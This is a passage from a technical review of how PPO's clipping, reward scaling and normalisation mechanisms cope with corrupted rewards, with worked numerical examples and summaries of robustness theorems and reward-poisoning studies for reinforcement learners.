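A corrupted reward affects the critic as well as the actor, because the critic's targets include the estimated advantages. It shifts the target at each step by as much as it shifts the advantage. Advantage normalisation does not protect the critic, because it changes only the policy's objective. PPO then uses the critic to compute the next batch's advantages, so the error can carry over even if every reward in that batch is correct.

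### How a wrong critic distorts clean samples

Suppose the critic overestimates one state by an amount e. The residual for the step out of that state is too low by e, and the residual for the step into it is too high by γe. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this gives an error of −e in the advantage of the action taken in that state, about +0.05e for the action before it, and slightly less for each earlier one. If e is 100, the advantage of the turn that leads the robot to that spot is about 5 too high. The true advantages at the warehouse junction are only +1 and −1, so the robot learns to go to a place that is no better than the others.

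The error of −e falls on every action taken in the overestimated state. Like the shift that advantage normalisation causes, it cancels out if the samples cover the actions evenly, but a batch is a small sample. Say the state has two equally likely actions with returns of 2 and 0, and the critic predicts 100.9 instead of 1. The advantages are then −98.9 and −100.9. If the robot chooses ten times and takes each action five times, which happens only about a quarter of the time, the first gradient step still favours the better action. If it takes the better action six times and the worse one four times, the step makes the better action less likely, because the large negative advantages lower the probability of whichever action the batch contains more of.

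A critic error does less harm when neighbouring states share it. If the critic is too high by e everywhere, each residual is off by only −0.01e, and the advantage of an action far from the end of the trip is off by about −0.17e. A sharp local error, which a single false target can produce, is more dangerous.

A critic damaged by a false reward normally starts to distort the advantages in the next iteration. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) recommends recomputing the advantages at the start of every epoch, because stale advantages can hurt performance. A learner that does this uses the damaged critic within the same iteration, on both clean and false samples.

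### Clipping the change in the critic's predictions

Many PPO programs restrict the critic in a way that resembles ratio clipping. Engstrom and colleagues list this value clipping among the features of the standard implementation that the PPO paper doesn't describe. Let V₀ be the critic's prediction for a state at the start of the iteration, V its current prediction, and w the value clip range. The loss for one sample is

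max( (V − target)², (clip(V, V₀ − w, V₀ + w) − target)² )

While the prediction is between V₀ − w and V₀ + w, the two terms are equal and the critic learns as usual. Outside this band the second term is constant, so the gradient is zero whenever that term is larger. This happens when the prediction has moved more than w towards the target and is closer to the target than the edge it crossed. If the prediction has left the band in the wrong direction, or has overshot the target by more than the distance from that edge to the target, the first term is larger and the gradient moves the prediction back towards the target.

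Suppose the robot visits one state ten times in a batch. The critic's earlier prediction for that state is 0, nine of the targets are 1, and a corrupted reward has made the tenth 1,000. The plain squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean of the targets, 100.9. With value clipping at w = 0.2, the gradient is zero for all ten samples once the prediction passes 0.2, so small gradient steps leave the prediction just above 0.2.

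Large steps can carry the prediction past 0.2 because value clipping, like ratio clipping, cannot act on the first gradient step, as Garg and colleagues point out. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step takes the prediction to 20.2. The false sample then has no gradient, and the nine clean ones pull the prediction down until it passes 1.8, where their gradients vanish too. It settles at about 1.7 after 17 more steps. That is far better than 100.9, but if training on the batch had ended after the first step, the prediction would have stayed at 20.2.

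Another common remedy is the Huber loss, which is half the squared error up to a threshold and linear beyond it, so the size of each sample's gradient is capped at the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the gradients from the nine clean samples of 1 and the false sample of 1,000 cancel when 9(V − 1) = 1, which gives V = 1.11. With a threshold of 10, V = 2.11. Replacing 1,000 with a million would change neither number.

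| Critic's loss | Prediction after one such batch | Prediction if every batch has the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100.9 | 100.9 |
| Squared error, value clipping at 0.2 | 0.2 | 100.9, after about 505 iterations |
| Huber, threshold 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Huber, threshold 10 | 2.11 | 2.11 |

The last column shows that value clipping limits how fast the critic's error grows, while the Huber loss limits how large it can get. A fault that recurs in every batch raises the clipped critic's estimate by 0.2 per iteration, and the 505 iterations are slightly more than the 488 of a one-million-step run in the PPO paper.

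The Huber loss works only while the false targets are a minority. With true targets of 1, false targets of 1,000 and a threshold of 1, the prediction settles at 1.67 when four of ten samples are false, but at 999.3 when six are. The loss does not correct a small error in every target, and like the median, it would also discount a correct target of 1,000.

Value clipping also slows recovery. At 0.2 per iteration, a critic that is wrong by 10 needs about 50 iterations to correct itself, roughly a tenth of that one-million-step run, and it computes the actor's advantages the whole time. A critic with the plain squared error could correct itself from one clean batch, given enough gradient steps. The clipping band follows the critic's last prediction, so after a long fault it limits movement away from the wrong value just as it earlier limited movement away from the right one. Larger gradient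 steps shorten the recovery because the clip does not limit the first step of each iteration, but for the same reason they let a false target do more damage.

### The clip range and the scale of returns

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the clipping range for the probability ratio has no unit, while the range for the critic is in the same unit as the rewards, even when both are set to 0.2. Engstrom and colleagues report that the standard implementation uses the same number for both, and Yu and colleagues do so in MAPPO.

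In the warehouse, the junction is worth 7, so a critic that starts at 0 needs 35 iterations to learn that value. Changing the unit of reward would change the number of iterations without changing the task. If the designers had counted rewards in hundredths, a delivery would earn 1,000, the junction would be worth 700, and the critic would need 3,500 iterations. If they had counted in hundreds, the junction would be worth 0.07, and value clipping would never interfere with a correct target.

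Reward scaling is one way to keep the value clip range from depending on the units of the reward. In the version that Engstrom and colleagues describe, the program keeps a rolling discounted sum of rewards, multiplying the old sum by γ and adding the new reward at each step. It tracks the standard deviation of this sum over the whole run and divides every reward by it. A value clip range of 0.2 is then roughly a fifth of the typical variation in returns.

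One false reward can distort the reward scale for a long time. With γ = 0.99, it shrinks by only 1 per cent per step in the rolling sum, so it adds about 50 times as much to the variance as it would if counted once. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 after 100,000 steps, and then a false reward of 1,000 arrives. Once that reward has decayed out of the sum, the standard deviation is about 23, so the program shrinks all later rewards to about a fifth of their former size. The critic learned at the old scale, so its predictions are now more than four times too high. The standard deviation falls slowly as clean steps accumulate, and is still 8.7 after a million steps. Restarting the sum at the end of each episode reduces the effect.

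The standard implementation also clips rewards after scaling them, usually to a range from −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. Scaling reduces the false 1,000 to about 169 when it arrives, and clipping to the wider range would then reduce it to 10. This protects both the actor and the critic because it happens before either uses the reward. But the scaling procedure includes the raw reward in its running statistics, so clipping the scaled reward doesn't protect the scale. Clipping also doesn't affect errors that fall within the range, such as a faulty sensor that adds 2 to every reward.

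**Value normalisation** rescales the critic's targets and leaves the rewards unchanged. Yu and colleagues subtract a running mean from each target and divide by a running standard deviation. They train the critic on these normalised targets, then convert its outputs back to the original scale to compute advantages. They do this because targets can change drastically as the policy improves.

An outlier also distorts the mean and standard deviation used to normalise the value targets. If one of 2,000 targets with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 is replaced with 1,000, the mean rises only to 7.5, but the standard deviation rises to 22.3. A state for which the network outputs 0.5 then goes from a value of 8 to 18.6, and a state with an output of −1 goes from 5 to −14.8. The gap between the two states becomes eleven times as wide, although the network has not changed. The pseudocode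 of Yu and colleagues names PopArt, a form of value normalisation that avoids this jump by readjusting the critic's last layer whenever the statistics change.

Even with PopArt, an outlier can loosen the value clip meant to limit its effect. If the program clips the normalised output, a range of 0.2 means 0.2 standard deviations, which the outlier increases from 0.4 to 4.5 in ordinary units. A Huber threshold grows in the same way.

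### Capping the size of the gradient

Gradient-norm clipping acts last, after the gradients of all samples in a minibatch are averaged. If the norm of the averaged gradient exceeds a threshold, clipping scales the gradient down until its norm equals the threshold. Engstrom and colleagues give a threshold of 0.5 for the standard implementation, and Yu and colleagues use 10.

Clipping the gradient norm limits the size of a step but does not correct its direction. Suppose a network has two weights and a minibatch has nine clean samples and one false one. Each clean sample has a gradient of 0.1 on the first weight and zero on the second, while the false sample has a gradient of zero on the first and 100 on the second. The average gradient is 0.09 on the first weight and 10 on the second. Clipping its norm to 0.5 shrinks these to 0.0045 and 0.5, so the step still almost entirely follows the false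 sample, and the clean samples' contribution is 20 times smaller than before. Capping each sample's gradient norm at 0.5 before averaging would give 0.09 and 0.05, which mostly follows the clean samples, but it requires computing a separate gradient for every sample.

The standard implementation applies the threshold to the combined gradient of the actor and the critic, so an outlier in one network's loss also affects the other. If a false target gives the critic a gradient of length 200 while the actor's has length 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 means the program divides both by about 400, and the actor learns almost nothing from that step.

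Capping also helps with Adam, the optimiser that most PPO programs use. Adam divides the step on each weight by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes. A huge gradient would inflate the average and shrink the steps that follow, and the cap prevents most of this.

### What ablations found with clean rewards

Engstrom and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes or replaces parts of a system to find out what each contributes. They tested four features of the standard PPO implementation: value clipping, reward scaling, the initialisation of the networks' weights, and a learning rate that falls during training. They trained simulated walking robots on two tasks with all 16 combinations of these features, choosing the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, initialisation and the falling learning rate each significantly affected the reward, and the best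 results required all three. They did not list value clipping among the features with a significant effect.

Andrychowicz and colleagues reached a more negative verdict, advising against both value clipping and the Huber loss. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks with randomly sampled settings, and compared the results near the top of each distribution, where the other settings are reasonably good. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried. The Huber loss did worse than the squared error on all five tasks at every threshold. Because the rewards were clean, the experiments cannot show how much either protection would help when targets are false.

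The same study found that gradient-norm clipping gave a small improvement and that the exact threshold mattered little. Value normalisation was crucial on two tasks, helped slightly on two others, and significantly hurt performance on the fifth, Walker2d. The researchers suspect that it works by changing how fast the critic learns. They had switched value clipping off for this test, which they suggest may explain why an earlier study instead found that a form of value normalisation helped on Walker.

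In cooperative games, Yu and colleagues found that value normalisation never hurt MAPPO and often helped considerably. It was critical in a task called *Spread*, where returns range from below −200 to 0. Their paper's formula for the critic's loss uses a clipped squared error, while its table of settings lists a Huber loss with a threshold of 10. A program can combine the two by computing both terms of the clipped loss with Huber errors and taking the larger. With normalised targets, a threshold of 10 means ten standard deviations, so a false target eight standard deviations from the critic's prediction still affects the critic as strongly as it would under a squared error. Their tests of clipping strength changed the policy and value clip ranges together, so they don't show the effect of value clipping alone.

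Value clipping is still used despite these results. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) used the clipped loss for the critic in a PPO baseline that they tuned with 600 trials per task. A strong baseline can evidently include value clipping, although this doesn't show that the clipping helped.

*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes an alternative to PPO, compares a critic that predicts the median return with one that predicts the mean. The two performed about equally well on one simulated robot task, G1-rough. If that held more widely, a critic that resists outliers might reduce performance less than the Huber results suggest, at least where large genuine rewards are not rare.

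*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) tests the effect of critic speed in a small artificial task, with value clipping switched off. It compares a slow critic, a fast one with ten times the learning rate, and one given the exact values. In the setting where ratio clipping became active, the interaction between critic error and ratio clipping was about five times as large with the slow critic as with the fast one, though small in both cases. Value clipping also slows the critic, so it may increase this interaction while the critic is catching up.

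## What has been proved about learning from corrupted data

Worked examples show how clipping handles a particular corrupted batch, but not how well the best possible learner could do with the same data. Several theorems establish this for particular kinds of corruption, but their guarantees apply to algorithms other than clipped PPO. The convergence proofs for clipped PPO assume that the rewards are correct.

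### A limit on every learner

In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who knows the environment and the learning algorithm, sees every action and its outcome, and can then replace the reward and next state with any values. The only restriction is that the attacker can tamper with at most a fraction f of the episodes.

They prove that for any learning algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, it fails to find a policy whose return is within

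f / (2(1 − γ))

of the best possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the shortfall is f/2 of that maximum. At f = 0.01 it is half a per cent, and more data does not reduce it.

The proof uses two environments that the attacker can make indistinguishable. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each trip that delivers a parcel on time. In each of two warehouses, 50 per cent of trips by the main aisle succeed. Trips by the side aisle succeed 51 per cent of the time in the first warehouse and 49 per cent in the second. By falsifying at most 1 per cent of trips, the attacker can make the side aisle's success rate appear to be exactly 50 per cent in either warehouse. The robot then cannot tell the warehouses apart, so any rule it follows falls at least half a percentage point short of the better aisle's success rate in one of them.

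### Natural policy gradient with bounded false rewards

The same paper contains a positive result for natural policy gradient, a method closely related to TRPO. The proof assumes that Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, is a weighted sum of known features:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

Here φ lists the features of a state and action, and w holds their weights, which depend on the policy. An environment with a finite table of states and actions always satisfies this assumption, because each state-action pair can have its own feature. At each iteration the learner fits w to the observed returns by least squares, then multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηw · φ(s, a)), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

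If the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, enough data brings the shortfall down to the order of

W √( |A| κ f / (1 − γ)³ )

W is the largest allowed length of w, and |A| is the number of actions. κ measures how well the learner's starting points cover what the best policy would encounter, and a value of 1 is good. The learner does not need to know f.

The result relies on the fact that a few bounded targets cannot move a least-squares fit very far. The squared error of the fit grows in proportion to the fraction of false episodes in that iteration, and the shortfall grows with the square root of that error, averaged over iterations. The bound is therefore loosest when the attacker spreads the corruption evenly. With f = 0.01, the square root of the false fraction averages 0.01 over iterations if the attacker falsifies every episode in 1 per cent of them, and 0.1 if the attacker falsifies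 1 per cent of episodes in every iteration. Frequent small errors also did more damage than rare large ones in the clipping examples, though for a different reason.

The bound shows how the loss scales with f, but it is too large to predict how much a particular robot would lose. For an environment with a finite table of states, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound of √(|A|κf / (1 − γ)⁵), up to constants and logarithmic factors. With two actions, κ = 1, γ = 0.99 and f = 0.01, this is about 14,000, although the return cannot exceed 100. The bound falls below 100 only if fewer than one episode in two million is false.

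### Filtering out unbounded false rewards

Without a cap on the false rewards, one enormous value can move a least-squares fit as far as the attacker likes. The filtered policy gradient algorithm replaces the least-squares step with a procedure called SEVER:

1. Fit the regression to the samples that remain.
2. Compute the gradient of each sample's squared error with respect to w, and subtract the average gradient.
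3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each sample by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
4. If the average score is below a threshold, stop. Otherwise draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, discard the samples that score above it, and start again.

In the earlier example, nine of the ten critic targets are 1 and the false one is 1,000. If the regression has a single weight, the first fit gives 100.9. The false sample then scores about 3.2 million, 81 times the score of about 40,000 for each clean sample. A random cut-off therefore removes the false sample and no others in about 99 draws out of 100, and the next fit gives 1.

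Like the median, the filter would also discard a genuine 1,000. The theorem excludes this problem by assuming that genuine rewards have a variance of at most σ², which also determines the threshold. Under that assumption the shortfall is of the order of

√( |A| κ (W² + σW) / (1 − γ)⁴ ) · f^¼

The table compares how the three results depend on f, leaving out all other factors.

| Result | Factor | f = 0.01 | f = 0.0001 |
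|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on every algorithm | f | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Natural policy gradient, false rewards between 0 and 1 | √f | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Filtered policy gradient, any false rewards | f^¼ | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm could close the gap between the first row and the last. Both guarantees also require starting points that already cover the important states. A variant that explores on its own has a weaker bound, proportional to f^(1/7) and to the square of the number of features.

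They also tested the filter outside the theory by building it into TRPO with neural networks and training six simulated robots. In 1 per cent of episodes, the attacker reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. Ordinary TRPO failed on all six tasks, while the filtered version did about as well as TRPO without an attack. With a multiplier of 100, a simulated cheetah trained with ordinary TRPO learned to run backwards. TRPO checks the size of every update, so this is strong evidence that limiting an update's size does not protect its direction. On the hardest task, ordinary TRPO still coped with multipliers of 1, 2 and 4, which fits the theorem about bounded rewards. The experiments used only three random seeds.

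### How large the false rewards must be

An attacker might instead be able to change every reward, but only slightly. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can raise or lower any reward by up to Δ to make the learner adopt a chosen target policy. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q(s, a) and moves each entry towards the latest reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

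They prove that the attacker can eventually shift any entry by at most Δ/(1 − γ) from its correct value. The attacker can reverse the order of two actions by raising one's value and lowering the other's, so the attack must fail if the gap between them exceeds 2Δ/(1 − γ). This gives the first two thresholds below. The last column is for a test environment with five states in a row and γ = 0.9, in which the attacker wants the agent to walk into a wall.

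| Threshold | Formula | Consequence | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest lead of the best action over the runner-up in any state | Below it, the learner ends up with the correct policy | 0.0069 |
| Δ₂ | (1 − γ)/2 × the largest lead of the best action over the attacker's choice in any state | Below it, the attacker cannot enforce the target policy | 0.0069 |
| Δ₃ | (1 + γ)/2 × the same lead as for Δ₂ | Above it, a fixed change to the rewards is enough | 0.132 |
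| Δ₄ | No formula, found by simulation | Above it, a fast adaptive attack works | 1 |

The theorems do not determine the outcome when Δ is between Δ₂ and Δ₃. Δ₃ is 19 times Δ₂ at γ = 0.9 and 199 times Δ₂ at γ = 0.99. In the test environment, attacks still succeeded at Δ = 0.1, which is below Δ₃.

A non-adaptive attacker bases each change to the reward only on the state, the action and the next state. The learner must then find the false rewards through its own exploration, and if it explores by taking occasional random actions, trying everything can take time exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker also sees the learner's table of action values, so at each step it can change the reward just enough to give the action it wants the highest value. It first steers the agent to a distant target state. Once the agent has learned the wrong action there, the attacker moves on to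 the next target state without undoing the first. If there are few target states, the attack takes only polynomial time in the number of states.

In the five-state environment, the learner disagreed with the target policy on about 9,430 of 100,000 steps under the fixed attack with Δ = 0.2, compared with 30 under the adaptive attack, which had a larger allowance of Δ = 1. In a further test with Δ = 2 for both attacks, the number of steps in disagreement still grew roughly exponentially with the length of the row under the best fixed attack, but only linearly under the adaptive one.

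These thresholds rely on Q-learning's guaranteed exploration, which PPO lacks. The adaptive attack also relies on the ability of a single reward to immediately change which action has the highest Q-value. PPO's policy changes over many iterations when the ratio stays within the clip range, so this kind of attack would probably be slower against it.

If false rewards differ from the true ones by at most Δ, the return of every policy changes by at most Δ/(1 − γ). Any learner that finds the best policy for the false rewards therefore loses at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) of true return. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, this bound is 2. It is the same with or without clipping.

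A learner can do better if it knows the attacker's strategy. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible to make a target policy the best by a fixed margin. The alternatives that the attacker had to make worse then end up exactly at that margin. The defence uses this pattern to find which true rewards are possible, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score across them. The policy's true score is then never below its score on the poisoned rewards. In a four-state example, the defence raised the true score from −0.42 to 0.03, while the optimal policy scored 0.34. The guarantee depends on the attacker behaving as assumed, and the method also needs a model of how the environment moves from state to state.

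### Several agents

With several agents, the usual aim is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The Nash gap is the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change, so it is zero at an equilibrium. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) bounds this gap when an attacker has altered a fraction f of a fixed data set. The data consist of pairs of recorded episodes, with a label for each agent indicating which episode it prefers. The theory covers linear Markov games, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

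The guarantee depends on what the clean data cover. If they cover every direction of the feature space, the bound on the Nash gap for n agents is of order n·f (with a slightly weaker exponent), plus a term that shrinks as the data set grows. If they cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent could deviate from it, the bound becomes n√f. Nika and colleagues report that earlier work had reached the linear and square-root rates for single agents and for two-player zero-sum games.

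Both of the paper's algorithms for Nash equilibria require an impractical amount of computation. The paper therefore also considers coarse correlated equilibria, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal and none gains by committing to a different policy before seeing it. Aiming for this kind of equilibrium keeps the √f rate and requires much less computation.

These algorithms have little in common with IPPO or MAPPO. They estimate each agent's reward function with a method that discards suspicious samples, compute cautious and optimistic values backwards from the end of the game, and look for the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap. None of these steps uses a probability ratio that could be clipped. The algorithms also learn from a fixed dataset, so corruption cannot change which data they see next, whereas a team of PPO learners keeps generating data with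 policies that earlier corruption may already have changed.

### Convergence proofs for clipped PPO

*Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) proves that the gap between a PPO variant's performance and the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T iterations. It treats the clipped objective as a classification problem in which the sign of the advantage is the label and the policy has to raise or lower each action's probability to match. A corrupted reward that flips an advantage's sign is therefore a wrong label. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a finite set of actions and very wide two-layer networks. A later paper by the same group, *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023), lists discrete actions and wide networks as the limitations of its analysis.

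The 2021 bound by Huang and colleagues includes the critic's error, which they make arbitrarily small with wider networks and more training steps. Neither helps if the rewards are false, because a better critic then predicts the false rewards more accurately. If the critic's error stays constant, their bound grows with √T instead of shrinking.

Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, come closer to allowing for corruption. They analyse shuffled minibatches and several epochs per batch, and prove that the gradient of the true return becomes small, up to an error that does not vanish. One part of this error, in the squared gradient, is

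12 H² G² b²

where H is the number of steps in an episode, G limits how strongly the network's weights affect the log-probability of an action, and b is the largest bias in the advantage estimates. Since the gradient itself cannot exceed HG times the largest advantage, the bound is informative only if b is less than about 29 per cent of that advantage.

The proof treats the bias abstractly, so bounded false rewards might count as a source of it. But b has to cover the worst case, so a fault that adds 10 to the reward at one rarely visited shelf can make b about 10, even if it affects only one reward in ten thousand. The analysis also uses a symmetric form of clipping, which, unlike standard PPO's, removes a sample's gradient on both sides of the band.

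*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* includes the critic's learning in its proof. It assumes that the reward mechanism stays fixed during training and that advantages are no larger than some bound Aₘₐₓ. A faulty sensor that adds 2 to every reward in the main aisle, and so favours the longer route, satisfies both conditions. The theorem would then guarantee progress towards a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of the wrong objective.

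That paper's bound also contains an error term for clipping, proportional to Aₘₐₓ²(1 + 1/ε)². If an outlier makes the largest advantage ten times larger, this term becomes a hundred times larger. Reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 more than triples the term if the limit on the KL divergence stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't support narrowing the clip range to protect against large false advantages, though it doesn't prove that narrowing it does harm.

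*Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) also proves convergence for a clipped objective, but uses exact averages instead of finite batches. None of these proofs covers an attacker who can alter a fraction of the data. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues named PPO as an open case for their filtering approach, and none of the later proofs resolves it.

### Why the robustness theorems do not cover PPO

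The proof by Zhang and colleagues depends mainly on the assumption that Q is linear in known features. Under that assumption, all the corruption passes through one regression, and they can bound how far the false episodes move the fitted weights. Natural policy gradient turns those weights into new probabilities by an explicit formula, so a small error in the fit causes a small error in the policy. A neural network critic has no comparable bound, because one false target can change its predictions in unrelated states.

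Huang and colleagues point out that clipping also leaves the new policy with no simple closed form, because which samples have a gradient can keep changing while PPO optimises its objective. To get around this, they first compute a target policy with a different optimisation method and then train a network to imitate it, which standard PPO does not do.

When nine of the ten samples of one action have an advantage of −1 and the tenth has 8.9, the clipped objective peaks at ρ = 0.8. Raising the 8.9 to 9.1 moves the peak to 1.2, although the average advantage changes by only 0.02, from −0.01 to +0.01. If natural policy gradient used this average in its exponent, the action's weight before rescaling would change by a factor of exp(0.02η), or about 2 per cent at η = 1. PPO may stop well short of either peak when the slope is this shallow, but advantage normalisation and Adam can both enlarge small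 gradients.

The lower limit of f/(2(1 − γ)) holds for every algorithm, so PPO can do no better in the worst case. These theorems do not show how much worse it might do.

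## What clipping does in ordinary training: measurements and ablations

The theorems do not establish how clipped PPO behaves on imperfect data, and most measurements so far come from training on correct rewards. These measurements are still relevant to corruption for two reasons. Ordinary training also produces outliers, so researchers can observe which ones clipping removes. In addition, clipping can slow the policy's response to a false reward only if the ratios stay close to the clip range, and researchers can measure this without corrupting any data.

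### Two sources of outliers

Garg and colleagues trained PPO on eight robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 30 random seeds per task. They recorded the gradient of every sample in minibatches of 64 and used kurtosis to measure how heavy-tailed the gradient lengths were. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and a few extreme values raise it sharply. Garg and colleagues report its fourth root, which is about 1.3 for a normal distribution and cannot exceed about 2.8 in a group of 64 values. A single outlier brings the fourth root close to that limit whether the outlier is a hundred or a million times the size of the rest, so the measure detects outliers but doesn't show how large they are.

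At the first gradient step of an iteration, a sample's advantage multiplies both its actor gradient and its critic gradient. Garg and colleagues found that both gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on, but stayed light-tailed when divided by the advantage, so at this step the outliers came from the advantages alone. Almost all of these outliers were negative advantages, while the distribution of positive advantages stayed roughly the same. The critic's predictions did not become more heavy-tailed, and the returns did so only slightly, so the researchers infer that the critic predicts too high a value before actions that turn out badly.

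The later gradient steps add a second source of heavy tails. To isolate it, the researchers removed ratio clipping, value clipping and gradient-norm clipping from PPO, then followed all 320 gradient steps on one batch at the start of training, at half the maximum reward and at the maximum. As the steps accumulated, the actor's gradients became much more heavy-tailed, especially early in training, while the critic's became only slightly more so. Dividing the actor's gradients by the ratio ρ removed the increase in heavy-tailedness.

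Robot policies make such ratios likely. They usually draw each action from a normal distribution, and if the new policy has the same mean as the old one but a larger standard deviation, σ′ instead of σ, the ratio is heavy-tailed. The chance that it exceeds a large value t falls in proportion to t^(−α), where

α = σ′² / (σ′² − σ²)

If the standard deviation grows by 10 per cent, α is about 5.8. If it grows by more than 41 per cent, α falls below 2 and the ratio has infinite variance.

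Garg and colleagues then tested PPO's safeguards on the same sequence of policies. They kept training with the unclipped objective, but at each step also computed the gradients PPO would have produced with its safeguards, adding the safeguards one at a time. Ratio clipping offset the outliers the ratios had caused, and value clipping offset the smaller effect in the critic. Neither changed the advantages, through which a false reward enters PPO.

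However, nobody poisoned the data in this study. The natural outliers were mostly negative, whereas an attacker's false rewards could have either sign. A fault that adds a little to every reward in one aisle might produce no outliers, so kurtosis would not reveal it.

### Treating the outliers directly

Garg and colleagues tested whether outlying advantages harm training by capping negative advantages in standard PPO, with a threshold tuned for each task. Reward improved on five of the eight tasks and did not change on the other three. The researchers consider tuning a threshold for every task impractical and offer the result as evidence that the outliers do harm. The tuning also favours the method, because a very loose threshold would reproduce PPO. The cap applies only to negative advantages, so it would not limit an advantage of +100 produced by a false reward.

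Their main proposal replaces the average gradient with a geometric median of means, the median of block averages described earlier. The learner splits each minibatch of 64 into eight blocks of eight. It finds the median by repeatedly taking a weighted average of the blocks' gradients, giving less weight to blocks further from the current estimate. Adam then turns the result into a step. The learner does this separately for the actor and the critic, and it needs only one gradient per block instead of one per sample.

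A theorem about heavy-tailed data motivates the method. Let δ be the allowed probability that an estimate from n samples misses its error bound. The bound for an average may have to grow with √(1/δ), but the bound for the median of means grows only with √log(1/δ). At δ = 0.001 these factors are about 32 and 2.6, ignoring constants. The theorem also sets the number of blocks, which is 25 for δ = 0.001. Eight blocks correspond to a δ of about 0.1.

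With the median and none of PPO's three kinds of clipping, the learner did significantly better than unclipped PPO on seven of the eight tasks, all but Hopper (a one-legged jumping robot), and came close to standard PPO. Garg and colleagues conclude that PPO's clipping mainly serves to offset heavy tails. This account fits less well with the fact that the median did not beat standard PPO, as the cap on negative advantages had. The median acts at every step, including the first, so it should also reduce the harm from outlying advantages. Perhaps it also discarded some large advantages that were correct.

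The median might protect against a few false rewards, but advantage estimation spreads the error from each one over many actions. A false reward late in a long trip puts 95 per cent of its error on 50 actions, which PPO then shuffles among the minibatches. In a batch of 2,048 samples, about 4 per cent of minibatches would have those actions in at least four of their eight blocks, enough to make the median unreliable. With two such rewards in separate trips, the share is about a quarter. Many of the 50 errors are small, so these figures overstate the damage from a moderate outlier, but not from an enormous one.

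### Whether ratios stay in the band

Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on a simulated humanoid and recorded the largest ratio in the batch every 25 iterations. This ratio consistently exceeded 1 + ε, both for standard PPO and for a version without its extra implementation features. The average KL divergence between successive policies nevertheless stayed below the limit of 0.07 they used for TRPO. The results were nearly identical on state–action pairs that the learner had not trained on.

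Those two findings are compatible because the largest ratio describes one sample and the average divergence describes the whole policy, so a few actions can leave the band while the policy moves little overall. According to Xie and colleagues, *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* found larger violations, with ratios as high as 40 on some tasks.

Xie and colleagues measured the average of |ρ − 1| over a batch and recorded its highest value in each training run. They used six MuJoCo tasks, five seeds and two sizes of policy network. With three layers, PPO's highest value was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks, but about 2,500 and 3,700 on the other two. With seven layers, it was between 113 and 4,019 on all six, and PPO's returns fell on every task. When the quadratic penalty described earlier replaced clipping, the value never exceeded 0.2 with either network.

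The expected value of |ρ − 1| over the old policy's actions is at most 2, because it equals twice the share of probability that moves. An average in the thousands over the recorded actions therefore means that the new policy gives some of them thousands of times their former probability density. The optimiser has fitted the policy to particular samples despite the clipping.

The limits that the clip range places on the effect of corrupted data therefore hold only if the ratio stays within that range. The minimum of 22 iterations for a false reward to raise an action's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, for example, assumes that the ratio never passes 1.2. A deep network whose ratios reach the thousands could make the same change in one iteration. Narrowing the clip range does not reliably prevent this. On Atari games with a larger image-processing network, Xie and colleagues found that PPO could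 not control the ratios even with ε = 0.1.

### Training without ratio clipping

Engstrom and colleagues also removed ratio clipping. They searched for the best settings for each method, then trained at least 80 agents for each result. The table gives the average reward, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Simulated robot | Standard PPO | PPO without ratio clipping |
|---|---|---|
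| Walker2d | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,867 (2,701–3,024) |
| Hopper | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 2,371 (2,316–2,424) |
| Humanoid | 806 (785–827) | 831 (798–869) |

They conclude that clipping is not necessary for high performance. The table supports this for Humanoid and, less clearly, for Hopper. On Walker2d, however, standard PPO was about 15 per cent better, and the intervals do not overlap.

The unclipped agents had other protection. Their best settings used policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times smaller than those of standard PPO, and their programs still capped the gradient norm and clipped rewards, to ±2.5 on Hopper, ±10 on Humanoid and ±30 on Walker2d. Garg and colleagues likewise used a learning rate almost four times smaller for their unclipped version. These experiments show that small steps can replace ratio clipping on clean data. They do not show what happens without ratio clipping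 at PPO's usual learning rate, or when a program without reward clipping receives a false reward.

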